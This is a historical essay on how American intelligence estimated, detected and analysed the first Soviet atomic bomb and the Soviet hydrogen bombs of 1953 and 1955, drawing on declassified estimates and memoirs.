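Analysts of the time defined high-grade ore as at least half uranium. The Soviet Union had none, and much of its ore was only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. American analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys. Pavel Sudoplatov, a Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that Moscow had deceived them about its ore, but Steury rejects this because the surveys are enough to explain the analysts' confidence. Drawing on the work of the anthropologist Charles Ziegler, he adds that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals, though the West had no direct evidence of them.

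The analysts also had a different way to measure Soviet uranium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, a large chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and was sending it east. By mid-January 1947 American intelligence had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons a month, purified by distillation.

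Calcium can remove the oxygen or fluorine from a uranium compound, leaving the uranium metal that a reactor needs as fuel. The Germans had made their uranium this way during the war. The calcium has to be very pure because any boron in it ends up in the uranium, where even traces absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues checked whether anyone outside an atomic programme had a use for 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, and nobody did. German makers of radio valves had bought about 5 tons a month in wartime, only 95 per cent pure, and all of American industry made three to five tons a year.

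The next step was to calculate how much uranium the calcium could produce. Each atom of uranium requires two atoms of calcium, which together weigh about a third as much. With no waste, 30 tons of calcium would therefore yield nearly 90 tons of uranium. Some is always wasted, and Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, gives 60 tons a month as a practical figure.

In June 1947 the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, about the same as two of the American reactors at Hanford, Washington. They compared this with their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply, which was 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, this would run out in less than four years. The analysts concluded that the ore could not support so large a project and that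 the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt recalls that nobody considered that the Soviet planners might know what they were doing and that the American ore figures might be too low, a failure he called hubris.

The agencies had much better figures by February 1954. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) estimated that East German ore alone had given the Soviet Union 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal by the end of 1953, and that other sources might have supplied as much again. In July 1949 the joint committee had expected the mines of Saxony, in East Germany, to run out in about a year, and the Soviet Union to obtain about 2,500 tons from all sources by 1957. By the 1954 estimate, East Germany alone had supplied four to six times that total, more than three years sooner.

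The 1954 figures are good evidence that the reserves had been badly underestimated, but they do not measure what the Soviet bomb-makers had in 1949, because they were also estimates and much of that uranium was mined after the first test. The geologists had been right that the ore was poor. In East Germany and the other satellite states, most of it contained between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent uranium oxide, so miners had to dig roughly 330 to 3,300 tons of ore for each ton of oxide. The CIA could account for the output only by supposing that workers sorted a vast amount of ore by hand.

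The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate what Stalin would sacrifice for a bomb. A deposit counts as a reserve only if somebody is willing to mine it, and no Western company would have mined the ore the Soviets used. Gordin makes a similar point about Groves, who concluded that the Soviet economy could never manage such a project under normal circumstances. But Stalin could deprive the civilian economy of resources, take factories from Eastern Europe and search Central Asia for uranium all at the same time.

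The ore figures may explain less about the date than Steury suggests. A first bomb does not need much uranium. The 514 tons of oxide that the analysts credited to the Soviet Union in June 1947 contained about 435 tons of uranium, and they later estimated that two Hanford-type reactors took about 200 tons to load. They expected each ton of fuel to yield between 200 and 400 grams of plutonium. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained roughly six kilograms, so 15 to 30 tons of spent fuel could supply enough plutonium for a similar bomb.

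Even on the low figures, a shortage of ore would have limited the number of Soviet bombs far more than it delayed the first one. The British also believed in a shortage, yet still estimated January 1951 for the first bomb. Low production of uranium metal, which the analysts also believed in, would have been a better reason to expect delay, but the calcium was evidence that Soviet factories were preparing to make a great deal of the metal.

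The ore figures caused larger errors in the forecasts of the stockpile. In 1948 Hillenkoetter estimated that the Soviet Union would have at most 50 bombs in 1955. In 1954 the agencies calculated that by mid-1955 it could have enough material for 390 bombs of 40 kilotons each, if it chose to make that kind.

### Machle's complaint and the secret reports

Willard Machle, who ran OSI, the CIA's scientific office, wrote to Hillenkoetter on 29 September 1949 about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" on the Soviet bomb. By conventional intelligence he meant estimates of ore supply based on prewar geology. The complaint was fair but slightly awkward for him to make, because his own office had issued the report of 24 August.

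Steury and Burr think the analysts neglected reports from secret sources about Bitterfeld. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted softer evidence from spies. This does not fit Lowenhaupt's account very well, because the Bitterfeld reports contained unusually hard evidence. A British agent in the works supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box. An American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found it good enough for reactors. Another source supplied a freight document for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow where the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium for the Soviet programme.

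The analysts believed all of this. In 1948 American and British intelligence officers planned to have the agent slip a special form of boron into the calcium to ruin the Soviet reactor fuel, and an American atomic agency lent them the boron. The agent lost his nerve, and the officers dropped the plan after the Soviet test.

By mid-1949 the analysts calculated that the Soviet Union had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for about 1,500 tons of uranium. But the ore estimate was lower, with 850 tons probable and 1,320 possible. They compromised by assuming a smaller programme than the calcium implied, with either one large graphite reactor or one that used heavy water.

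Lowenhaupt and his colleagues also missed a clue to the date of the first bomb. In November 1946 the Soviet authorities sent Bitterfeld purity limits for calcium based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that the Soviets could do this because their research reactor had started at Christmas. At the time, he and his colleagues supposed that the new limits came from a much smaller experiment that could not sustain a chain reaction. A correct reading would have brought their earliest date for the bomb very close to the true one.

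### Mirror-imaging

Historians often accuse the estimators of mirror-imaging, and they were certainly doing it when they used the American timetable, but the dates show that this did little harm. Mirror-imaging misled them more when they tried to work out which kind of reactor the Soviet Union was building.

A natural-uranium reactor needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. Heavy-water reactors tolerate more impurities in their fuel, so a country that insists on extremely pure uranium is probably building a graphite reactor. In retrospect, Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody drew this conclusion from the calcium. He thought this was because the United States had used its purest uranium in both kinds of reactor, and the analysts assumed the Soviet Union might do the same.

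The available evidence also influenced the estimates. Arneson's note records definite proof of heavy-water production, but "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviet Union was making or buying reactor-grade graphite. The joint committee considered both heavy-water and graphite reactors possible. It calculated that a programme relying on heavy water alone could not produce a bomb before mid-1951, because it would not have enough.

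Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, told Stalin in 1946 that he would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The CIA learned only in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor was a 100-megawatt graphite one. It had less than half the power of a Hanford reactor, so the American model was also a poor guide to the reactor's power.

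### Espionage

Steury finds that ORE did not believe Soviet spies in the American bomb project had helped the Soviet programme, and that the CIA still held this view in July 1950. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had confessed to passing its secrets to Moscow. At the October 1949 hearing, Senator Edwin Johnson had asked why the Soviet Union should "stumble on to the very best way" to make a bomb without help from somebody. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet scientists were highly proficient.

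Burr, drawing on the historian David Holloway, writes that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. By that estimate, an unaided Soviet programme would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That range is later than the CIA's earliest date and includes the British forecast of January 1951, but it is still about two to three years before mid-1953, the CIA's most probable date. Ignorance of the spying may therefore explain why the test came before the CIA's earliest date, or why the British forecast was late, but it does not explain most of the error in the CIA's most probable date.

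The analysts did not know that Klaus Fuchs was spying for the Soviet Union, but this may explain little of their error. They had judged that a lack of good uranium ore would cancel out any advantage the Soviet Union gained from spies or German scientists. If they had known about Fuchs, they might well have made the same argument about him and kept their estimated dates for the first Soviet bomb.

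### Too little attention

ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury points out that it devoted none of them to the Soviet atomic bomb. It was busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian elections and the question of whether Moscow meant to start a war. Some relevant evidence was public. Two researchers at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, later went through Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported their finding that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American work, although most people believed it had begun after the war.

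Steury's count is a little unfair to the specialists, who reported on the Soviet project roughly every six months and studied Bitterfeld in great detail. If neglect was the problem, it was among the generalists, who seem to have copied the specialists' dates without asking what they were based on. Neglect also cannot explain the mid-1953 estimate, since the specialists chose that date.

The generalists were certainly poorly informed. On 9 September 1949 Hillenkoetter told Truman that aircraft had found unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific, and that the first possibility to consider was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Very few people knew of this, and the CIA's next paper on the subject was presumably written without that knowledge. On 20 September, three weeks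 after the test and three days before Truman announced it, ORE gave the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb as mid-1953.

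## How the first Soviet test was detected

Intelligence estimators were still predicting a Soviet bomb for 1953 when a separate group of airmen and chemists picked up debris from the first one, within five days of the test. Detecting a test was easier than predicting one. An atomic explosion in the open air releases radioactive fission products, which no natural process makes in any quantity, and even a police state cannot stop the wind from carrying them abroad. But the aircraft, filters and laboratories had to be ready beforehand, when official forecasts implied there would be nothing to find for years.

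### Preparing for a test that nobody expected soon

Lewis Strauss, a banker who had become one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked in April 1947 what anyone was doing to detect foreign atomic tests. He feared what Burr calls an "atomic Pearl Harbor". According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Navy Secretary James Forrestal assumed that one of the services was keeping watch, but learned from a few telephone calls that none was.

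By 1947 a committee was working on a plan to detect atomic explosions, which the Central Intelligence Group (renamed the CIA later that year) set out in *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947). Listening posts and earthquake stations would locate large explosions, aircraft and ships would collect debris, and laboratories would establish whether an explosion was atomic. The committee thought the full network would take about two years. It wanted air sampling to start at once, because nobody could recognise bomb debris without knowing the normal level of radioactivity in the air, and further American tests would soon change that level. This was a reason to start early even if the first Soviet test came as late as forecast.

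On 16 September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The resulting Atomic Energy Detection System came under a secret Air Force office called AFOAT-1. *The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock, 1966), an insiders' history for the CIA's journal, points out that Eisenhower's order provided no money and set no priority.

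Many scientists doubted that a distant nuclear test could be detected. In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques existed or could be developed. Oppenheimer expected a bomb exploded high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to catch. One night in March 1948, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston instrument company called Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger grains. In American tests at Eniwetok in the Pacific that spring, filters caught usable debris thousands of miles away, supporting his calculation, while the seismic and acoustic methods did poorly.

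Funding was still short. AFOAT-1 estimated the cost of its first programme at $30 million, but the military research board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. In September 1949 a review panel recommended a further cut, and by the 16th the board had ordered an end to new spending. Laboratories were then analysing debris from the Soviet test, and AFOAT-1 persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

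The detection network was still only partly built when the Soviet test came, 26 months after the 1947 committee had asked for two years. The one element the committee had wanted to start immediately was enough to detect the test.

### The filter, the rain and the cloud

On 3 September 1949 a B-29 weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. A counter in Alaska measured 85 radioactive counts a minute from the paper. AFOAT-1 had lowered its alarm level from 100 to 50 only on 1 August. Under the old level this reading would not have raised an alarm, although a second paper from the same flight, which gave 153, would have. This was the system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had all had natural causes.

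Staff in Washington spent the Labor Day weekend plotting the decay of the sample's radioactivity, which looked more and more like that of fresh fission products. They still found it hard to believe that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. Northrup and Rock recall that a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

AFOAT-1 sent up more aircraft. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights between Guam and the North Pole, and from California to the British Isles, brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. The crews did not know why they had to depressurise the aircraft every three hours to change a piece of paper. When the cloud headed for Britain, Truman allowed the Air Force to tell the British, whose own flights north of Scotland then picked it up. Burr notes that the next routine British flight was not due until 14 September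 and might have missed important evidence.

Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who worked on the Navy's cheaper method, describe it in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. In 1948 they noticed that radiation counters on their laboratory roof in Washington jumped whenever it rained. They began collecting rain from clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and treating it with aluminium sulphate, which makes fine particles sink to the bottom of the tank. The Kodiak counters responded strongly to rain that fell between 6 and 17 September 1949, and its residue gave tens of thousands of counts a minute. The Navy team had asked for $80,000 for a network of such stations. Critics objected that the method depended on rain falling in the right place, but in practice it always did.

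A Navy chemist had also sampled pond water in Alaska and the Aleutians in July 1948 and found no fission products. This was fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union had not already exploded a bomb in the air undetected.

### Working out the date and the design

Tracerlab's chemists in California dissolved the filters and separated the fission products to work out what they called "radioactive birthdays". Fission creates the various isotopes in known proportions, and each then decays at its own fixed rate, so the ratio of any two works as a clock:

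age = ln(ratio at creation ÷ ratio now) ÷ (decay rate of the faster isotope − decay rate of the slower)

Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of about 2.7 days and barium-140 has one of about 12.8 days, so the ratio of the first to the second falls to about a quarter of its starting value in a week. Such ratios can be used to calculate the age of the debris. If several pairs of isotopes give the same age, all the fission happened at once, as in a bomb. A reactor makes fission products over weeks or months, so debris from a reactor accident would give different ages for different pairs.

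The laboratories agreed on the period but differed in precision. The Navy dated the fission to no earlier than 24 August, and Los Alamos dated it to within the past month or so. Tracerlab's date was midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, an hour from the actual time of the test. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because Tracerlab's time is exactly the middle of the range AFOAT-1 reported, 27 to 30 August.

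Weather Bureau analysts traced the winds backwards and dated the test to between 27 and 29 August. The scientists who reviewed the evidence would place it only somewhere in Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a range that covers most of the width of the Soviet Union. Analysts identified the test site at Semipalatinsk later, when they went back to the acoustic records and found weak signals at two stations. The research board had considered acoustic work too unpromising to fund.

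AFOAT-1 also used the debris to infer the bomb's design. Neptunium-239 forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and the amount present indicated that the bomb contained a good deal of ordinary uranium. AFOAT-1 concluded that it was a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, chaired the final review. His panel, which included Oppenheimer, heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. On 20 September the panel reported that most alternative explanations were technically unlikely and that it believed an atomic bomb had exploded.

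### How far each test should have raised confidence

Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveillance*, which he gave Truman on 9 September 1949, listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. A volcano was a serious candidate because one had reportedly erupted north of Japan the day before the flight.

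Suppose an analyst knew only that 111 alarms had all been natural. A standard rule for something that has not happened yet adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. This gives a 1 in 113 chance that the next alarm is a bomb, or odds of 1 to 112. Each test result then changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if it was a bomb ÷ chance of the result if it was not)

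If a test came out positive 90 per cent of the time after a bomb and 3 per cent of the time otherwise, each positive result would multiply the odds of a bomb by 30. These figures are invented and probably understate the accuracy of the chemists' tests. With them, one positive test would raise the chance of a bomb from under 1 per cent to 21 per cent, a second would raise it to 89 per cent, and a third to 99.6 per cent.

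The calculation is valid only if the tests can go wrong independently. Two filters from one aircraft often can't, and some B-29s had caused false alarms because they still carried contamination from Eniwetok. Using a second aircraft deals with that problem. Rainwater collected and analysed by other people also guards against a mistake at Tracerlab. The Navy's detectors could give different results from the Air Force's, and had registered nothing when AFOAT-1 sent out an alert in mid-August. But even a hundred more samples of the same cloud could not show whether it came from a bomb or a wrecked reactor, which required a different kind of evidence, such as the matching ages. Chemists later extracted plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater, and its mixture of isotopes also pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

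Someone who trusted the 1953 forecast might have started with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Three positive laboratory tests would then raise the probability to only 73 per cent, and a fourth would raise it to 99 per cent. On these assumptions, a bad forecast delays the right conclusion by one round of laboratory work. AFOAT-1 could also use a sensitive alarm, since a false one led only to some extra chemistry and a few flights.

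### The memorandum of 20 September

Intelligence Memorandum 225, in which the CIA repeated its mid-1953 forecast after the test, has the same date as the Bush panel's letter. Burr blames the error on the Office of Reports and Estimates losing touch with scientific intelligence, but secrecy seems to explain it at least as well, because the analysts had probably not seen Hillenkoetter's report of 9 September.

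A note by State Department official Carlton Savage records that on the afternoon of 19 September George Kennan, the department's chief policy planner, told four colleagues about the explosion. They worked until eleven that night preparing answers to questions the news would raise. The next day the CIA issued a forecast that they already knew was wrong. Hillenkoetter also knew it was wrong, but it is unclear whether he saw the forecast before it went out.

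Secrecy was so strict that when Lockhart and Blifford wrote up their first successful rainwater analysis in 1948, officials classified the report Top Secret and for a time would not let them read it, because neither had the right clearance. The restrictions did little damage in September 1949, since the memorandum was out of date for only three days before Truman spoke. But because of them, the CIA's written estimates are an unreliable guide to what the agency's director knew.

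### Truman's announcement and the American response

Truman delayed announcing the test. According to notes by his aide George Elsey, filed with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949), the military wanted an immediate release. Truman held back because he wanted to be certain, and because Britain was about to devalue the pound and he thought two shocks at once would be too much. As late as 21 September, according to Savage, the American and British foreign ministers were still advising against an announcement. Northrup and Rock recall that a rumour about to reach the newspapers finally forced the announcement. On 23 September Truman said, without explaining how he knew, that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks".

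Burr writes that the Soviet government wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. It did not test again until September 1951. Without the filters, Washington might have gone on planning for a first Soviet bomb in mid-1953 for up to two more years. Detection also helped analysts correct their picture of the programme when, in October 1949, the CIA inferred from the explosion that at least one Soviet plutonium reactor had been running since about October 1948.

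Detecting the test did not show how many bombs would follow or when Soviet aircraft could deliver them. In early October, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet aircraft could bomb the north-western United States and fly home. Burr says this assessment had little to do with the real situation.

Detection also could not give any notice before the first bomb existed, and this limitation shaped the argument over the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". Time's *A Matter of Energy* reports that on 5 October 1949 Strauss, who had pressed for the detection system, urged an all-out effort to build the new weapon. In November the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lilienthal (1949), set out the commission's views for Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. The commissioners agreed that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test of such a weapon and that developing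 one would take at least three years. If Washington waited for a Soviet test before starting, it would then be without its own hydrogen bomb for at least three years.

The commissioners disagreed about how dangerous that gap would be. Lilienthal thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would deter Moscow until it closed, and he and two others opposed going ahead. Gordon Dean objected that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He and Strauss wanted to try secret negotiations first and build the weapon if the talks failed.

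On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet test clearly prompted this decision, since the Commission's memorandum describes its review as a response to the discovery. But physicists had been discussing the weapon for years, and according to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, most of the other proposed responses only enlarged existing programmes, such as finding more uranium and making more atomic bombs. The confession of the spy Klaus Fuchs, who might have given Soviet scientists a start on the hydrogen bomb, was another influence in the final week. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that Truman's advisers discussed it just before voting two to one in favour.

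Truman gave his order before anyone had a workable design. That March, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked through the favoured version by hand and concluded that it was "a fizzle", according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history.

The test's influence on NSC 68 is harder to isolate. This interagency report of 14 April 1950 called for a huge increase in military spending, and Burr describes the loss of the atomic monopoly as only one of the stimuli behind it. The Communist victory in China was another. Truman did not adopt the programme until after North Korea invaded the South in June. Burr adds that the bomb had made Stalin more willing to support that invasion. If he is right, the Soviet test helped bring about American rearmament by encouraging the invasion, whether or not anyone in Washington had forecast or detected the test.

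## The Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1953 to 1955

Supporters and opponents of an American hydrogen bomb had both assumed that the United States would detect a Soviet hydrogen bomb test. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a device about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and the Americans collected its debris. The Soviet government called it a hydrogen bomb, but the Americans still had to work out what kind of weapon it was. If it used the two-stage design that the United States had first tested nine months earlier, the Soviet Union had caught up.

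### The estimate of June 1953

On 9 June 1953 the heads of the intelligence agencies approved NIE-65, an estimate of the Soviet bloc's strength through 1957. The agencies wrote that they had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing thermonuclear weapons, which use fusion (CIA, 1953). They knew of basic research that might be related and thought Soviet industry was increasingly able to make the materials.

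The agencies judged that if Soviet scientists relied on what the spy Klaus Fuchs had told them, they might be testing fusion reactions by mid-1953, but a full-scale device before mid-1954 was "very unlikely". If the scientists had found a different, more advanced approach on their own, field tests were possible by mid-1954. Advanced models might come sooner if spies had learned of later American work. The agencies also judged that bombs of 200 to 500 kilotons were probably within Soviet capability, although they based their stockpile figures on bombs of 30 to 100 kilotons.

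The lack of evidence is not surprising, because most of the German specialists in the Soviet atomic project, who later became valuable witnesses, were still in the Soviet Union. Burr (2018) reports in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* that Moscow kept most of them until 1954 or 1955, giving them several years of routine factory work before their release so that their knowledge would be out of date.

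The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was more than three years old when the American agencies approved NIE-65 in June 1953. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bombs, later reconstructed its history from the archives. According to his *The Race Accelerates*, the Soviet government ordered a layered hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced the American programme. It wanted a yield of one megaton, a weight of at most five tons and a first test in June 1952. The designers missed that date and a later one of March 1953. On 15 June 1953, six days after the approval of NIE-65, they signed their final report on the test device and predicted a yield of 300 kilotons, give or take 100.

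### Malenkov's claim and the August test

On 8 August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, told the Supreme Soviet that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet designers first tested one four days later, and it yielded about 400 kilotons, the top of their predicted range. On 20 August the newspaper *Pravda* announced the test of "one of a variety of hydrogen bombs". Americans called the test Joe-4 because it was the fourth Soviet nuclear test and Stalin's first name was Joseph.

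The Soviet device was a sphere about 1.5 metres across, weighed about 4.5 tons and could be dropped from an aircraft. The American device of November 1952, code-named Mike, yielded more than ten megatons but weighed some 80 tons. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the Soviet Union could therefore seem to be ahead in usable weapons. That impression would have helped the physicist Edward Teller and others who thought that opponents of the hydrogen bomb, especially J. Robert Oppenheimer, had held back the American programme.

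### Reading the debris

Hans Bethe analysed the debris with the physicists Enrico Fermi, Richard Garwin and Lothar Nordheim. Their report of 11 September 1953 is still partly secret, but in the released parts they concluded that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium rather than plutonium and had produced "a substantial thermonuclear reaction". They also concluded that it was not a two-stage bomb and that fusion had served mainly to make the fission more efficient.

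The panel's detailed reasoning is not public, but Soviet scientists described similar methods when they examined American debris. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, looked for uranium-237, which can form when a fast neutron from fusion knocks two neutrons out of a uranium-238 nucleus. They compared its quantity with that of barium-140, an ordinary fission product. The ratio was 4.6 for the Soviet bomb of August 1953 and 0.16 for an ordinary atomic bomb tested in September 1954.

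Analysts also measured silver and cadmium. When a slow neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the two fragments usually differ in size, so middle-sized nuclei such as silver-111 and cadmium-115 are rare. Very fast neutrons split nuclei more evenly. For uranium-235, the ratio of these rare products to barium-140 rises from about 0.01 with ordinary fission neutrons to 0.17 with fusion neutrons. Analysts can use this ratio to estimate how much of the fission was caused by fusion neutrons.

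Telling a layered bomb from a two-stage one takes further evidence. The fuel in a two-stage bomb is much denser, and its neutrons are packed so closely that nearby uranium nuclei absorb many in succession. In Mike, some nuclei absorbed 17 neutrons, which produced elements nobody had seen before. Bethe's panel probably looked for such very heavy nuclei and found too few for a two-stage bomb.

Bethe had a stake in the answer, since a two-stage Soviet bomb in 1953 would have embarrassed him. In a secret memorandum of May 1952 he had argued, against Teller, that Fuchs's information could not have led the Soviet Union to a usable hydrogen bomb. But Soviet records support the panel. Wellerstein and Geist found that the Soviet designers also privately regarded their device as a glorified booster. The panel expected the design to scale up poorly, and by mid-1954 the designers had found that they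 could hardly get more than 0.5 to 1 megaton from it without a lot of costly tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen.

Calling the device a "hydrogen bomb" is partly a matter of taste. Fusion supplied roughly 20 per cent of the energy in Mike, about the same share as in the Soviet device, because Mike too had a uranium casing that fusion neutrons split. J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said of the Soviet claim, "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" The important difference was that Mike had two stages, and designers could make a two-stage bomb almost as powerful as they liked.

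Officials in Washington took the test seriously. On 17 September Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, advised Eisenhower that the evidence was incomplete but that the Soviet Union was making substantial progress on hydrogen weapons, according to a summary of his *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (1953). Bethe's panel wrote that the yield was "certainly enough to cause concern".

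### The estimates of 1954 and 1955

In February 1954 the CIA and its partner agencies issued NIE 11-3A-54, the summary of a longer estimate of the Soviet atomic programme of the same date. They credited the Soviet Union with bombs of up to about one megaton. They thought fusion in the August 1953 test had boosted the fission but added little energy itself. They were right that boosting was the main effect, but they somewhat understated fusion's direct contribution, which was 20 per cent of the 400-kiloton yield, or 80 kilotons, equal to four Nagasaki bombs.

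Later accounts put the yield of the August test at less than half the one-megaton figure. The agencies may have overestimated the test or expected a larger version of the bomb. A larger version was a reasonable guess, because the bomb Soviet designers prepared for production contained two to three times as much tritium and uranium-235 as the one they tested.

Boosting greatly increased the threat even without a two-stage bomb. The agencies calculated that by mid-1957 the Soviet Union could have unboosted bombs with a total yield of 32 megatons. If it used the boosting methods of 1953 instead, the total would be 97.5 megatons, including 80 bombs of one megaton each.

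In May 1955 the agencies estimated in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* that the Soviet Union could have weapons of ten megatons or more by mid-1956. Their example of a 1958 stockpile included 230 weapons of between 500 kilotons and ten megatons.

| Estimate approved | American judgment | Soviet work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1953 | No evidence of thermonuclear weapons; full-scale test based on Fuchs very unlikely before mid-1954 | Layered bomb almost ready to test |
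| 16 February 1954 | Boosted bombs of up to about one megaton | Two-stage bomb sketched in January, without the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel |
| 17 May 1955 | Ten megatons or more possible by mid-1956 | Two-stage bomb specified in February and due for testing that year |

The agencies seem to have based the higher figure in 1955 on an assumption that Soviet scientists would manage what American scientists had already done. The figure did not come from Soviet tests, and the agencies noted that the 1954 series had included no advance in large weapons. Their assumption was an example of mirror-imaging, but in this case it was right. By then the Soviet designers had known the essential idea for about a year.

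### The two-stage test of November 1955

On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a two-stage bomb, code-named RDS-37, over the Semipalatinsk test site. It yielded 1.6 megatons, about half its full yield, because the designers had replaced some of the fusion fuel with inert material to protect people living nearby. The bomb fitted into the same casing as the layered device of 1953 and released four times as much energy. The United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in 1956.

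American intelligence agencies had expected such a weapon, though they had not predicted the test date. They had estimated that the Soviet Union could have multi-megaton weapons by mid-1956, seven months after the test, but had not forecast that it would. They overestimated the yield, at least for this design, which would have produced only about three megatons at full power. Even so, they gave good strategic warning, much better than any they had given of the first atomic bomb.

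The CIA later interviewed a man who had probably seen the explosion. He had been working at a soda plant in Kazakhstan when he felt a sudden pressure on his eardrums and briefly lost his hearing. The ground shook, the buildings swayed, and he saw the upper third of a large fireball above the south-western horizon, as bright as the sun through haze. He later heard that several people had died. The experience made him realise that the pressure waves he had noticed in earlier years had also come from nuclear tests.

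In the CIA's 1957 report of the interview, the man dated the explosion to 8 December 1955. A State Department official wrote in the margin that no test was known to have taken place that day. Burr thinks the man was describing the test of 22 November, which fits the size of the effects he described. His account is vivid, but it came too late to warn anyone and could not have shown how the bomb worked.

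### Where the Soviet design came from

Only 27 months separated the layered test from the two-stage one, and some writers have suspected that Soviet scientists got the idea for the second from the United States. Most of what Fuchs, the obvious suspect, knew about hydrogen bombs was wrong. When he left Los Alamos in June 1946, the favoured design was the "classical Super", in which a fission bomb would ignite a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the reaction would spread along it. By the end of 1950, American calculations had shown that the fuel would probably lose heat faster than it produced it. Bethe wrote in his 1952 memorandum that anyone who followed Fuchs would fail in the same way.

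Teller replied that Fuchs knew more than this. In 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had designed an igniter for the Super that used radiation to compress a small charge of fusion fuel, an important part of the later two-stage bomb. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) reports that a former Soviet intelligence officer, Vladimir Barkovsky, described collecting papers on the igniter from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Barkovsky showed sketches of the design at a conference in 1996.

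Goncharov agrees that Fuchs's plans reached the Soviet Union. But the Soviet designers thought a shock wave would be a simpler way to ignite the charge, so they kept Fuchs's version as a backup and never analysed it. American scientists did pursue a similar igniter, and Teller built on that work in 1951 when he and Stanislaw Ulam devised the two-stage bomb. Fuchs's papers still helped start the Soviet programme by prompting the government in 1948 to recruit the group in which Andrei Sakharov invented the layered bomb.

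In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) proposed that the secret had instead reached the Soviet Union in the fallout from Mike. Very heavy nuclei in the debris were evidence that the fuel had been strongly compressed, which Bethe called the "key to the whole business". Bethe told them the three years between Mike and the Soviet two-stage test were about what he would expect if Soviet scientists had started from the debris. He also said British scientists had got the idea from Soviet debris, which the Americans had given them. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had wanted to postpone Mike partly because they feared what the Soviet Union would learn from it. But Hirsch and Mathews conceded they did not know whether Soviet scientists had used the fallout.

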